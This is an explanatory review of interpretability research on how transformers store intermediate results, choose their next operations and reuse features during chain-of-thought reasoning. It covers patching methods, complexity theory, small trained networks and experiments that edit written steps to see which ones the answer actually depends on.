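# Working parts of chain-of-thought reasoning: storage, control flow and feature composition inside language models

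## What a modular account of chain-of-thought reasoning claims

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Many solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before the final answer. Given (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, a model may write 4 + 17 = 21, then 21 * 2 = 42, then 42 + 7 = 49. These steps are easy to read, but it is much harder to see what happens inside the network as it produces them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, have studied this for several years.

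One possible answer, the modular account, is that the work is divided among parts, somewhat as it is in a computer. One part stores the 21, another selects multiplication as the next operation, and the model reuses both in other problems. On the opposite view, many overlapping pathways share the work, and no one could isolate a "store" or a "selector".

The arithmetic problem comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which reports that Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, answered 49 with no written steps. It is a good test case because the values 21 and 42 appear in neither the question nor the answer, so if they turn up inside the network, the network has presumably computed them. The order of the steps is also fixed, because 21 has to be found before it can be doubled.

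### How a transformer produces text

Almost every large language model is a transformer. It first cuts the text into *tokens*, which may be words, fragments of words, digits or punctuation marks. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one layer and one token position is an *activation*. The *residual stream* is the running state at a position through the stack, and every layer reads from it and adds to it.

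A layer contains two sorts of component. *Attention heads* copy information from earlier token positions to the current one, and they can never look ahead. The *feed-forward layer*, or multilayer perceptron, works on each position by itself. Interpretability researchers tend to think of attention as routing and of feed-forward layers as a memory for facts, though that is a rule of thumb. Both write by addition:

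new stream = old stream + outputs of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward layer

Whatever one component writes stays available to all later layers unless something cancels it. GPT-2 small, an early model that researchers still study, has 144 attention heads (12 in each of 12 layers), and Llama-2 7B has 1,024.

After the last layer, an *unembedding* step converts the final vector into a score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. The system turns these scores into probabilities and uses them to select the next token. One run through all the layers, called a *forward pass*, produces one token. To get another, the system appends the new token to the text and runs the network again.

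This loop matters for multi-step problems because information only moves up through the layers within a forward pass. If a result first appears in layer 30, layer 5 cannot use it, at the same position or any later one. Once the model writes the result as the token "21", it enters the next pass at the first layer, and every layer can use it. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, identifies depth as the main bottleneck when a model reasons without writing, because the number of layers is fixed and some problems need more consecutive steps than the layers allow. When the model writes out its steps, each token extends the computation.

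### Where written steps came from

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, started from the same limit, that a transformer answering in one pass uses as much computation on an easy problem as on a hard one. They trained models to write their working into a buffer called a *scratchpad*. For 29 + 57, the training text gave the sum and carry for each column before the answer, 86. After training on numbers of up to eight digits, these models could also do some nine- and ten-digit additions, and larger models did better. Models trained only on the answers failed at these longer additions completely. Using a scratchpad also raised a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy at evaluating polynomials from 31.8% to 50.7%.

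The same researchers had models write out the execution of Python programs line by line, with the value of every variable after each line. On small synthetic programs, this raised a fine-tuned model's accuracy from 20% to 41.5%. But with only a few hundred human-written programs to learn from, the scratchpad model got 5% right, compared with 10% for the model that answered directly. The format is still suggestive, because it visibly separates the current state from the choice of what to do next. Nye and colleagues also noted that a model with a written scratchpad doesn't need to hold all of its intermediate state in activations.

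Soon afterwards, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got the effect without training. They put eight worked examples into the prompt, each with its reasoning written out, and the model did the same. This more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. It helped only once models reached around 100 billion parameters. That threshold applied to the models of 2022, and by 2026 researchers were studying written reasoning in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) records an even simpler prompt, the instruction "Let's think step by step."

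Wei and colleagues also ran controls to test why the steps help. When the model wrote only dots, one for each character in the needed equation, it did about as well as with no steps. The same happened when it wrote its reasoning after the answer. So both the content of the steps and their position before the answer seemed to matter. However, Pan and colleagues cite later work in which models solved problems while writing only filler dots, so extra forward passes can be enough in some settings.

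The terms *scratchpad* and *chain of thought* now overlap in use. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a scratchpad, where results are stored and reused in later steps, from a chain of thought, where values simply appear one after another. *Scratchpad* can also mean a store inside the model's activations, so the word needs the qualifier "written" or "internal".

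Developers train *reasoning models*, usually by reinforcement learning or on another model's traces, to write long chains of thought without worked examples in the prompt. The output is less orderly than the solutions of 2022. *When2Think* (2026) describes it as a sequence of "thoughts", each made up of several steps, with words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" marking changes in the line of reasoning. Since the prompt no longer supplies a template for these changes, something in the network has to produce them.

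### Three hypotheses

The modular account is really three claims, and they could fare differently.

The *storage* hypothesis is that the model keeps an intermediate result in a place researchers can identify. Between computing 21 and doubling it, the model might store the number in the written text, the activations, or both.

The *control* hypothesis is that some mechanism selects the model's next operation: continuing, looking something up, checking, backtracking or stopping. Programmers call this control flow. In the example, this mechanism would explain why the model multiplies by 2 after reaching 21 instead of adding the 7 or recomputing the sum.

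The *composition* hypothesis is that a model has a stock of *features* that combine into longer computations, with the same features used in many different problems. A feature is a direction in activation space that stands for a recognisable property or concept. One feature might stand for "this is an addition" and another for "the running total is 21".

A model could store information well without having a distinct component that selects the next step. The text written so far may make that step obvious enough for ordinary next-token prediction to produce it. Training rewards correct predictions and doesn't require the network to be organized into distinct components.

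### Tools for looking inside

*Probing* means training a small classifier to predict some property from a model's activations. In *How to think step-by-step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) probed Llama-2 7B as it reasoned about invented creatures ("numpuses are rompuses"). They trained classifiers to predict, from the activations at two creature names, whether the text linked them positively, negatively or not at all. A linear classifier failed, but a nonlinear one succeeded and did best between layers 10 and 15. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

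The *logit lens* applies the unembedding step at an intermediate layer to list the tokens that the activation there most resembles. Lincroft and colleagues give an example from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, where the list for the activation at "Tower" in layer 20 has "France" first and "Paris" third. For the arithmetic problem, one would look for "21" at intermediate layers. Readouts from early layers are often gibberish, and a token at the top of the list may have no influence on the output.

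*Activation patching* is an experiment on the network, where the previous two methods only read from it. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. The first uses a clean prompt, and the experimenter saves the activations. The second uses a corrupted prompt, which differs in one key respect. The third repeats the corrupted prompt but overwrites one activation with its saved clean value. If the clean answer comes back, that activation carried the information that mattered. The usual score is

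score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is a measure of how far the model favours the clean answer. A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it restored the clean behaviour fully. Suppose the corrupted prompt is (5 + 17) * 2 + 7, with the answer 51, and the measure is the logit of "49" minus the logit of "51". With invented values of 4 for the clean run, −2 for the corrupted run and 2.5 for the patched run, the score is (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75. That one activation restored three quarters of the gap.

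The direction of the patch also matters. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient for the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the originals were necessary. Suppose two heads each supply the 21 and either one is enough. Restoring one head brings the answer back, but corrupting one changes nothing, so an experimenter who ran only the necessity test would conclude that neither head mattered. Even with both tests, patching finds only parts that process the difference between the two prompts.

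*Ablation* removes a component to see which abilities the model loses. The crude form sets the component's output to zero. *Mean ablation* instead replaces the output with its average over many inputs, because zero is an arbitrary value that may disrupt the network for reasons unrelated to the component's function. Dutta and colleagues switched to mean ablation after zeroing attention heads disrupted the whole computation.

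*Steering* adds a direction v to a model's activation h while the model runs, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength and a negative α pushes the other way. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites earlier studies that found a direction separating true statements from false ones and made models answer more truthfully by pushing along it. The paper also reports an attempt to steer the causal role of the chain of thought, which failed to switch the model from one type of behaviour to another. Successful steering shows that a direction can influence behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on it.

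*Sparse autoencoders* address a different problem, that of finding the features in the first place. Networks seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons, so a single neuron responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

activation ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

where the d's are the directions and almost all of the a's are zero. Training penalises both inaccurate reconstruction and the use of too many directions. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, worked with a close relative, the transcoder, which reproduces the output of feed-forward layers from sparse features. Their dictionaries for Claude 3.5 Haiku ran to 30 million features. The substitute is imperfect: in a small 18-layer model, swapping their features in for the feed-forward layers preserved the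 most likely next token on about half of the test prompts.

### What would count as a module

"Module" is a loose word, and almost any positive result can look like evidence for one. Five criteria make it stricter.

A module should be *locatable*, meaning that a patching sweep over layers, heads and positions should give high scores in a few places and low scores elsewhere. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, ran such sweeps on models solving logic puzzles in writing. They looked at the tokens where the model picks a premise, stops picking premises, or picks a rule. For each decision, patching about 3% of the heads restored most of the clean behaviour. The heads that read the facts and rules from the prompt were harder to locate, because their contributions were spread over earlier layers. The control hypothesis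 does better on this test than one might have expected.

It should be *describable*, meaning that a short account of what it does should make predictions. Probes, the logit lens and sparse features supply candidate accounts. If the account is "this activation holds the running total", then changing the 4 to a 5 in the prompt should change the value it holds from 21 to 22.

A modular account should be causal, and only interventions can establish that it is. Patching the 22 into the original problem should produce 51 instead of 49. Ablation and steering can also provide evidence, which is strongest when tests of sufficiency and necessity agree.

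A working part should be *reused* across tasks, which can be tested by making the same intervention in several of them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests this with directions that each correspond to a word the model is disposed to say, and that together make up what the paper calls the J-space. The researchers replaced the direction for one concept with that for another, such as France with China, in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. Across sixteen such question types, the answer changed to match in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the intervention. Countries worked best and number words worked badly, so this method may not work well for finding the 21.

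Finally, it should be *separable*, meaning that researchers can change or remove it without disturbing the rest. Testing this requires ablating it and measuring unrelated abilities. When Nguyen and colleagues ablated their logic heads, accuracy on two logic benchmarks collapsed, while removing the same number of random heads had little effect. The models still wrote in the correct format, but without the logic. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell by a smaller but not negligible amount, so I would call the heads partially separable at best.

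### The rival picture

Dutta and colleagues started with a modular hypothesis. They divided the reasoning of Llama-2 7B into ten subtasks of three types (deciding, copying and inferring) and expected each type to have a distinct circuit, meaning a connected set of components. Instead, the attention heads they had picked out for inference performed well on all ten subtasks, and the three sets of heads overlapped heavily. Several heads wrote the same answer at once, drawing it from different places: the question, the steps already written and the worked examples in the prompt. Llama-2 is an old model and whole heads are coarse units, so smaller components might still specialize by type of subtask.

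Models also have redundant parts. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which do little until an experimenter disables the main head and then make up for much of the loss, about 70% in one study. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, argue that redundancy is part of normal operation. They tested GPT-2 on a simple task in which the model should follow "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". They found one circuit for the task, then searched for another with a penalty for reusing the first one's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each under 4% of the total, and shared only 96. Each did the task perfectly with everything else set to zero.

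The result shows what parts of the network can do alone, which may differ from what the intact network does. Deleting either circuit from the full model cut accuracy to about 46%, even though more than nine tenths of the other circuit remained. This drop should not occur if the two mechanisms are fully independent.

Other work gives mixed evidence on whether a behaviour has only one circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found structurally different circuits with the same function in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, and *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that groups of neurons sufficient for a behaviour need not be unique in three families of pre-trained models. In contrast, *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit it had identified for telling living things from non-living ones and searched for a replacement.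 In all four models, the best replacement recovered almost none of the behaviour, although the search could have missed a larger, more diffuse backup.

Overlap threatens the modular account more than redundancy does. If a model keeps the 21 in two places, each may still work as a store, and the experimenter just has to intervene on both. But if the same heads hold the 21 and select the multiplication, no intervention on those heads can change one without changing the other.

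## Storage and control in constructed and small trained transformers

In a large language model, it is hard to tell which heads store the 21 and which select the multiplication. This is easier in two other kinds of transformer. Researchers have built some by choosing every weight by hand, so they know which parts store values and which select the operation. They have also trained small networks on a single task and analyzed them almost completely. Both lines of work start from a limit on what any transformer can do in one forward pass.

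### Why written steps add computing power

Complexity theory sorts problems by how much work they take as the input grows. The class *P* contains the problems that an ordinary computer program can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps for an input of length n stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. One example is checking whether the roads on a map connect two towns.

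*TC⁰* contains the problems that logic gates can solve in a fixed number of rounds of parallel work. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. A gate may take any number of inputs, and the number of gates may grow as a power of n. But the depth, meaning the longest chain of gates from input to output, has to stay the same however long the input gets. (Theorists call such an arrangement of gates a circuit. It is a different thing from the circuits that interpretability researchers look for.)

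One forward pass stays within TC⁰. The proofs, surveyed in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), replace each part of each layer with a small block of gates. Attention is the part that needs MAJORITY gates, because a head averages over up to n positions. The number of layers is fixed, so the stacked blocks also have a fixed depth. These proofs let the precision of the model's numbers grow slowly with n. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that with a fixed number of bits, the model falls into a weaker class without MAJORITY gates. Circuits in that class cannot even compute whether a long string has an odd number of 1s.

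Arithmetic with brackets seems to lie outside TC⁰. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, studied such expressions over the integers modulo a prime. They proved that no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width can evaluate them at every length in one pass, assuming that TC⁰ differs from NC¹, a class of circuits whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Most theorists believe the two classes differ, but no one has proved it. The theorem concerns expressions of unbounded length, so it doesn't conflict with Claude Opus 4.5 answering (4 + 17) * 2 + 7 without written steps.

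A transformer with five layers and five heads per layer can evaluate arithmetic expressions of any length if it writes out the intermediate steps. It rewrites the expression with one more operation done each time, so 21 * 2 + 7 becomes 42 + 7 and then 49. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, models that answered directly mostly scored below 60%, while models that wrote their steps learned the tasks.

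Li and colleagues explain more generally why writing out steps helps. For any circuit with T gates, their transformer writes T tokens, each the output of one gate. At every step, attention fetches the values of the gate's two inputs from the question or from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward layer computes the output. Each written result re-enters at the first layer, so T written steps allow T consecutive operations. They suggest that dots didn't help in the control that Wei and colleagues ran because dots carry no result back.

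The number of steps also affects what a transformer can compute. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, found that for an input of length n, about log n steps add little or nothing. Li and colleagues offer the intuition that a circuit can try every possible chain of written tokens in parallel, since a chain of log₂ n binary tokens has only n possible versions. With a number of steps proportional to n, a transformer can simulate any *finite state automaton*, a device that is always in one of a fixed number of states and updates its state with each symbol it reads. With polynomially many steps, transformers solve exactly the problems in P.

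Merrill and Sabharwal prove this for an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified normalisation step. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a 2026 proof that transformers with ordinary softmax attention can simulate any computer program if there is no limit on how much they write. They also list whether TC⁰ and P are different classes as an open question. The added power from written steps therefore depends on the conjecture that the classes differ when a model's precision grows with n. It is proven for models with fixed precision, because written steps let them decide whether the number of 1s is odd.

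Li and colleagues also tested the theory on a problem that is probably outside TC⁰, working out the combined effect of a series of shuffles of five objects. Small transformers solved the task with written steps, but without them mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing among five options. To test whether the steps helped only by supplying more training labels, the researchers trained other models to predict the same intermediate results without feeding them back in. Those models failed on the shuffles.

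For the storage hypothesis, the same conjecture implies that a transformer that solves arbitrarily long problems of this kind must use the content of what it wrote, because with uninformative tokens the whole computation would stay in TC⁰. At the lengths people use in practice, only causal tests on the written tokens can show whether it does. The theory also leaves open how the network finds the right token to read or the right operation to apply.

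### A computer built by hand

Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023), in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, designed weights that make a transformer execute programs. The network transforms a grid of numbers, with one column per position, rather than writing text. Its whole output becomes the input to the next run.

Some of the columns are memory, some hold the program's instructions, and the rest are an internal scratchpad for whatever the network is working on. The scratchpad also holds a *program counter*, the address of the next instruction to execute.

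Each column's address is its number in binary, written with +1 and −1 in place of 1 and 0. To compare two addresses, an attention head multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. The total is highest when the addresses match, so a head given an address attends to the column at that address and copies its content. The network looks up both data and instructions this way.

Its simplest version has a single instruction, SUBLEQ(a, b, c), short for "subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero". The network subtracts the content of memory cell a from that of cell b and stores the result in b. If the result is zero or negative, it jumps to instruction c; otherwise it continues to the next one. With unlimited memory, this one instruction is enough to write any program.

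Suppose cell a holds −17 and cell b holds 4. The instruction then computes 4 − (−17), which is 21, as follows.

1. An attention head takes the address in the program counter, finds the column with that address, and copies the instruction into the scratchpad. The instruction is just the three addresses a, b and c.
2. Two heads working side by side use addresses a and b to fetch −17 and 4.
3. Feed-forward layers flip the bits of −17 and add 1, which turns it into 17, and then add the 4 to get 21.
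4. An attention head copies the 21 into cell b, over the old value.
5. A feed-forward layer sets a flag f, which is 1 if the result is zero or negative and 0 otherwise. Here f = 0.
6. Further feed-forward layers use the flag to choose the next address.
7. A final layer cleans up small errors, since softmax attention is never perfectly focused, and the loop starts again.

The choice in step 6 is one line of arithmetic:

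next = 2·ReLU(p − f) + 2·ReLU(c − (1 − f)) − 1

Here p is the address of the following instruction, c is the jump address, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. When f = 0, the term with c vanishes and the result is p. When f = 1, the term with p vanishes and the result is c. If cell a had held 17, the subtraction would have given −13, and the program would have jumped.

The machine needs nine layers with two heads each, however long the program is. Versions with up to 13 layers invert matrices and train a small neural network by gradient descent. The counter, the data and the flag would each meet the criteria for a module, since they occupy separate rows of the grid and one could change any of them without changing the others.

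A language model writing a chain of thought can add tokens but cannot overwrite old ones. Merrill and Sabharwal show how a transformer can still simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer whose head moves along a tape one cell at a time, reading and overwriting symbols. The transformer records every move and every symbol as new tokens. To find the symbol under the head, it adds up all the moves so far to get the current cell, finds the last time the head was there, and reads the symbol written then.

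### Iteration heads

Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer to go through a list, update a running state after each item, and write the state down. One task was parity, in which the state is 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 if it is even.

For the input 1 0 1 1, the running states are 1, 1, 0, 1. Not counting an initial token that names the task, the digits occupy positions 1 to 4, an end-of-input marker occupies position 5, and the model writes the states after it. Suppose the model has written the first two states, 1 and 1, and now needs the third. Its current position is 7, which holds the second state.

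The first attention layer looks for the end-of-input marker and retrieves its position, 5. The feed-forward layer after it subtracts: 7 − 5 + 1 = 3. The second attention layer goes to position 3 and retrieves the digit there, a 1. The last feed-forward layer combines this digit with the current state, and 1 + 1 is even, so the model writes 0. All four steps work the same way:

| Current position | State so far | Marker found at | Digit position | Digit read | State written |
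|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 (start) | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The state is the token at the current position, so it is already in the residual stream there and the model doesn't have to look it up. Cabannes and colleagues call this two-layer arrangement an *iteration head*.

The researchers worked out the mechanism on paper before finding its attention patterns in the trained networks. The patterns were nearly the same whatever the digits were. When the researchers forced the attention to follow the ideal pattern exactly, accuracy stayed perfect. When they blocked the first layer's attention to the marker, or the second layer's attention to the digit, accuracy fell to near chance.

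In another experiment, they trained a network only to copy its input, then retrained just the last feed-forward layer on parity. It reached 100% in fewer than 20 passes through the training data. The attention layers that step through the list didn't have to change, only the rule for updating the state. In other settings the two parts were less separate, and the update rule was spread over the feed-forward layer, parts of the second attention layer and the unembedding.

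Iteration heads also carry over between tasks. Networks trained from scratch on parity needed about 1,000 passes through the data to learn it. Networks that first spent 200 passes on a different task, repeatedly multiplying the state by the next number and adding 1 (modulo 11), learned parity in under 300 passes in total. They reused the iteration head they had already formed on the first task.

This is a small-scale version of the modular account, in which the written text is the store, attention selects what to read next, and a feed-forward layer performs the operation. The control is very simple, with a program counter but no jumps, because the network always moves on to the next item and applies the same rule.

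Training didn't always produce this mechanism. Networks with narrower vectors had trouble with the position subtraction, and some learned a workaround in which the first layer packed digits into pairs and the second attended only to every other position. Single-layer networks could also learn to write correct parity steps, so they must have used a quite different mechanism. Parity is in TC⁰, since one can add up all the digits at once and check whether the total is odd. At lengths up to 32, some narrow networks did better when they answered directly than when they wrote steps.

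### Searching a tree within a forward pass

The iteration-head networks keep all their intermediate results in the text. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann et al., 2024) studies a task that requires more computation before each token. The network receives a scrambled list of the connections in a tree and has to write the path from the root to a goal. It has six layers, one head per layer and 1.2 million parameters.

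The trained network finds a path through a tree by working backward from the goal, which computer scientists call *backward chaining*. Suppose A is the root, with branches to B and C, and B has branches to D and E. If the goal is E, working backward is easier because every node has only one parent, whereas at A, nothing shows whether to go to B or C. The network first stores both ends of each connection at the lower node's position, so E's position also records that its parent is B. It then climbs one level per layer, from E to B and from B to A. Because B lies between the root and the goal, the network writes B as the next step.

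Because the network climbs one level of the tree per layer, six layers are too few when the goal is more than five connections away. In those cases, the network climbs from several nodes at once, producing path fragments that it can join. Pan and colleagues describe the positions that hold these fragments as "register tokens", which act as working memory. If that isn't enough, the network looks one step ahead and makes an informed guess.

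This network has an internal store, in the activations at certain positions, because the task requires more consecutive steps than the layers allow. Its control comes mostly from the order of the layers. Each layer climbs one level, so the network needs no separate component to trigger each climb.

Transformers can also carry out the same search in the text they write. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies one-layer transformers that write out the route from goal to root and then write it again in reverse. The model has to switch from climbing to reversing when it reaches the root, and nothing in the prompt marks that point. This switch is a very small example of the control flow that reasoning models would need to move from one line of thought to another.

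### A finite state automaton in the feed-forward layers

In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) examined the update rule more closely, using tasks with 60 possible states instead of two. In the hardest task, A5, the network must compute the combined effect of a series of shuffles, each drawn from the 60 "even" shuffles of five objects. At every step it combines the current state with the next shuffle, so it has to get 60 × 60 = 3,600 combinations right.

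The researchers first compared several kinds of one-layer network. Transformers with written steps learned all the tasks at every length tested. Transformers with pause tokens instead of written steps failed on longer sequences, as Li and colleagues' theory would suggest. An LSTM, an older design that carries its state forward in its activations, also learned the tasks. But when the researchers trained the networks on series drawn from only some of the shuffles and tested them on mixtures of all the shuffles, the LSTM failed, while the transformer with written steps still got everything right.

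To find the parts responsible, Zhang and colleagues trained a 12-layer network with the architecture of GPT-2 small and applied activation patching. The feed-forward layers contributed most. The first processes the next shuffle at its own position in the input, attention brings that information to the current position, and the last few feed-forward layers produce the new state. The final layer accounted for 72% of the rise in the correct state's logit.

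The researchers then tried to assign individual neurons in these layers to states. If the network contains an automaton, the same neurons should be active whenever two prompts lead to the same state, even if the prompts look quite different. Different states should activate different neurons. For two prompts with sets of active neurons A and B, the measure is

overlap = (number of neurons in both A and B) / (number in either)

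The overlap should be 1 for prompts that lead to the same state and 0 for prompts that lead to different states. The average score was 0.991 out of 1.

The results are less clear for single neurons. The researchers could assign 90% of the neurons in the last feed-forward layer to a state, but by a lenient standard, and only 15.5% matched their state perfectly. The neurons active for a given state also varied between steps of the sequence. The neuron assignments rest on correlations and the logit lens, while the causal evidence is for whole layers and heads.

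In one of three further tests of the automaton under less ideal conditions, Zhang and colleagues added noise by replacing some of the written states with wrong ones. Errors in older states made almost no difference, but an error in the most recent state cut accuracy on the next state to 0.017. A faithful automaton should behave this way, because it computes the next state from the current one, and in these tasks a wrong state never leads to the right successor.

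Training on data that contained such errors raised accuracy from 0.017 to 0.896. The retrained network recovered the correct state from a second copy, held in the activations at the position before the wrong token, where the network had computed that state as its prediction. It read this copy by attending to that position in its last layer. When the researchers blocked this attention, a probe could no longer find the correct next state, while the same block made little difference to a network trained without errors. So a network that normally stores its state in the text can also learn to read it from activations when its training data contains errors.

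To test skipped steps, the researchers trained a network on solutions that left out some of the states at random. Probes found the next state and the two after it in the activations at a single position. When the researchers suppressed the next state, the one after it almost disappeared too. The network was apparently computing the missing states in successive layers, much as the tree-search network climbs one level per layer.

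The network's accuracy fell sharply on sequences longer than those it was trained on. After training on sequences of up to 20 shuffles, it scored 0.99 at length 20, 0.87 at 22, 0.24 at 24 and zero at 30, even with the most favourable treatment of positions. The LSTM scored 1.00 at all of these lengths. A true automaton has no maximum length because it applies the same rule at every step. The network may have learned the rule well but been unable to find the right shuffle to apply it to at unfamiliar positions, which would be a failure of control. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that the wrong neurons became active beyond the training length. But near the end of somewhat longer sequences, the right neurons partly reactivated without correcting the answer, so the cause is still unclear.

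### From small models to pretrained ones

A construction such as Giannou and colleagues' shows that attention and feed-forward layers can implement a memory and a conditional jump. It gives no reason to expect that training will find the constructed weights, and they caution that their design has nothing in common with how developers train language models.

The small trained networks show which mechanisms training can find, but under conditions that favour neat ones. Each network handled one task at a time, with one token per item. In the iteration-head and automaton studies, the training data also spelled out the steps. A language model has to extract the items from ordinary sentences and choose among many possible operations. Cabannes and colleagues suggest that code and mathematics in the training data could produce iteration heads in large models, with early layers condensing each sentence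 into something like a single item, but they didn't test this. Zhang and colleagues found the automaton again in a network six times as large, but they had trained it on the same artificial tasks.

Evidence from pretrained language models is more mixed. Dutta and colleagues found overlapping heads in Llama-2 7B, which count against separate parts. Pan and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which language models given a multi-part instruction carried out its parts at different depths, much like the layer-by-layer staging of the tree-search network. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue found heads for picking premises and rules in logic puzzles, which come closer to a control mechanism. However, those choices depend on the content of the puzzle, whereas an iteration head only has to move to the next position. The result supports localised control in pretrained models, but it doesn't show that they contain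 iteration heads.

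## Written reasoning steps as storage

In the small trained networks, iteration heads read the running state from the text at every step. If large language models do the same, a written step works like a variable in a computer program, storing a value that later steps use. In the running example, the model would write 4 + 17 = 21 and then double the written 21 without adding 4 and 17 again.

To test this, an experimenter can change the 21 to 24, delete everything after it, and let the model continue. If the model is using the written number as the variable, the next steps should be 24 * 2 = 48 and 48 + 7 = 55. If the answer is still 49, the model got the 21 from somewhere else, perhaps by adding 4 and 17 again, since both are still in the question. An answer of 55 is much better evidence than any other wrong answer, which could result from the edit disrupting the calculation.

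### Editing a written value

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, ran this kind of test on Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small language model they had fine-tuned on two tasks. One was long multiplication, with every digit and carry written out. The other was finding the path with the largest sum through a grid of numbers, moving only right or down and writing down the best total for each cell. The model was nearly perfect at multiplication when it wrote out the steps, but without them it began to struggle once both numbers had three digits and failed completely on larger ones.

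The researchers then replaced one number in the model's working on four-digit multiplications and had it continue from there. In 8493 * 7, for example, they changed a carry from 2 to 4. The model wrote 59471 instead of 59451, which is what long multiplication gives with a carry of 4. Across all the multiplication problems, the output matched the prediction in 7,383 of 9,999 trials, or 74%. The success rate on the grid task was higher.

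About half of the failures were shortcuts. In one case, the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9 while the model was multiplying 7967 by 1000. The next digit changed as expected, but the model still wrote the correct product. Multiplying by 1000 only requires copying the number and appending three zeros, so the model didn't need the digits it had just written. Most of the other failures were mistakes in combining digits or adding partial products.

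Zhu and colleagues found that models trained on solutions without words such as "carry" and "digit" did about as well as before, so the models seem to rely mainly on the numbers. They also replaced the digits of each intermediate result with a single special token, whose input vector encoded the whole number. Multiplication accuracy hardly changed, although accuracy on one size of grid fell by 9%. A stored value apparently doesn't have to be readable, as long as the model can feed it into the next forward pass.

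Accuracy fell to almost zero for values of three or more digits when they left out too much by merging neighbouring grid cells, which made the model do up to three operations between stored values.

These results show that a language model can use written numbers as variables. However, the model tested had trained on tens of thousands of solutions that all followed the same procedure, and it could not do the task any other way. A model that writes its own steps for an ordinary problem may have other ways to solve it.

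### Load-bearing and decorative steps

A written step is *load-bearing* if changing its content changes the final answer, and *decorative* if it doesn't. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* reports edits to the reasoning of three models that had no task-specific training. The researchers took problems that a model had solved correctly in several steps, altered one step, deleted the rest, and had the model continue. The table gives the share of continuations that ended in a wrong answer.

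| Model | GSM8K (school word problems) | MMLU (general knowledge) | BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

On school word problems, Gemma nearly always reached the right answer despite the edit. This suggests that a model that can easily solve (4 + 17) * 2 + 7 would probably still answer 49 if someone changed the 21 in its first step to 24.

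The columns aren't quite comparable, because the researchers changed numbers and operators on GSM8K but used verbal edits on the other two, such as a confident assertion of a wrong answer. They therefore ran the missing combinations on Gemma. Verbal edits on GSM8K led to wrong answers only 6.5% of the time. Numerical edits on a hard arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard did so 64.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% on GSM8K. Adding 1 to a number had about the same effect as more than doubling it.

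An edit does the most damage when it changes a value that the remaining steps need. On that arithmetic task, verbal edits caused errors only 18.6% of the time, and numerical edits had much less effect on logic and counting tasks than on arithmetic.

The cleanest comparison is probably within MMLU, where every question has the same multiple-choice format and the researchers used the same set of edits. The error rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for "global facts". Difficulty here is specific to each model and measured by how often it answers correctly. Llama was less accurate than Gemma on all three benchmarks and followed the altered steps more often.

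One explanation is that a model relies on a written value when it can't easily recompute it. That would also fit the multiplication results, since the fine-tuned Qwen model could not multiply four-digit numbers without its written steps.

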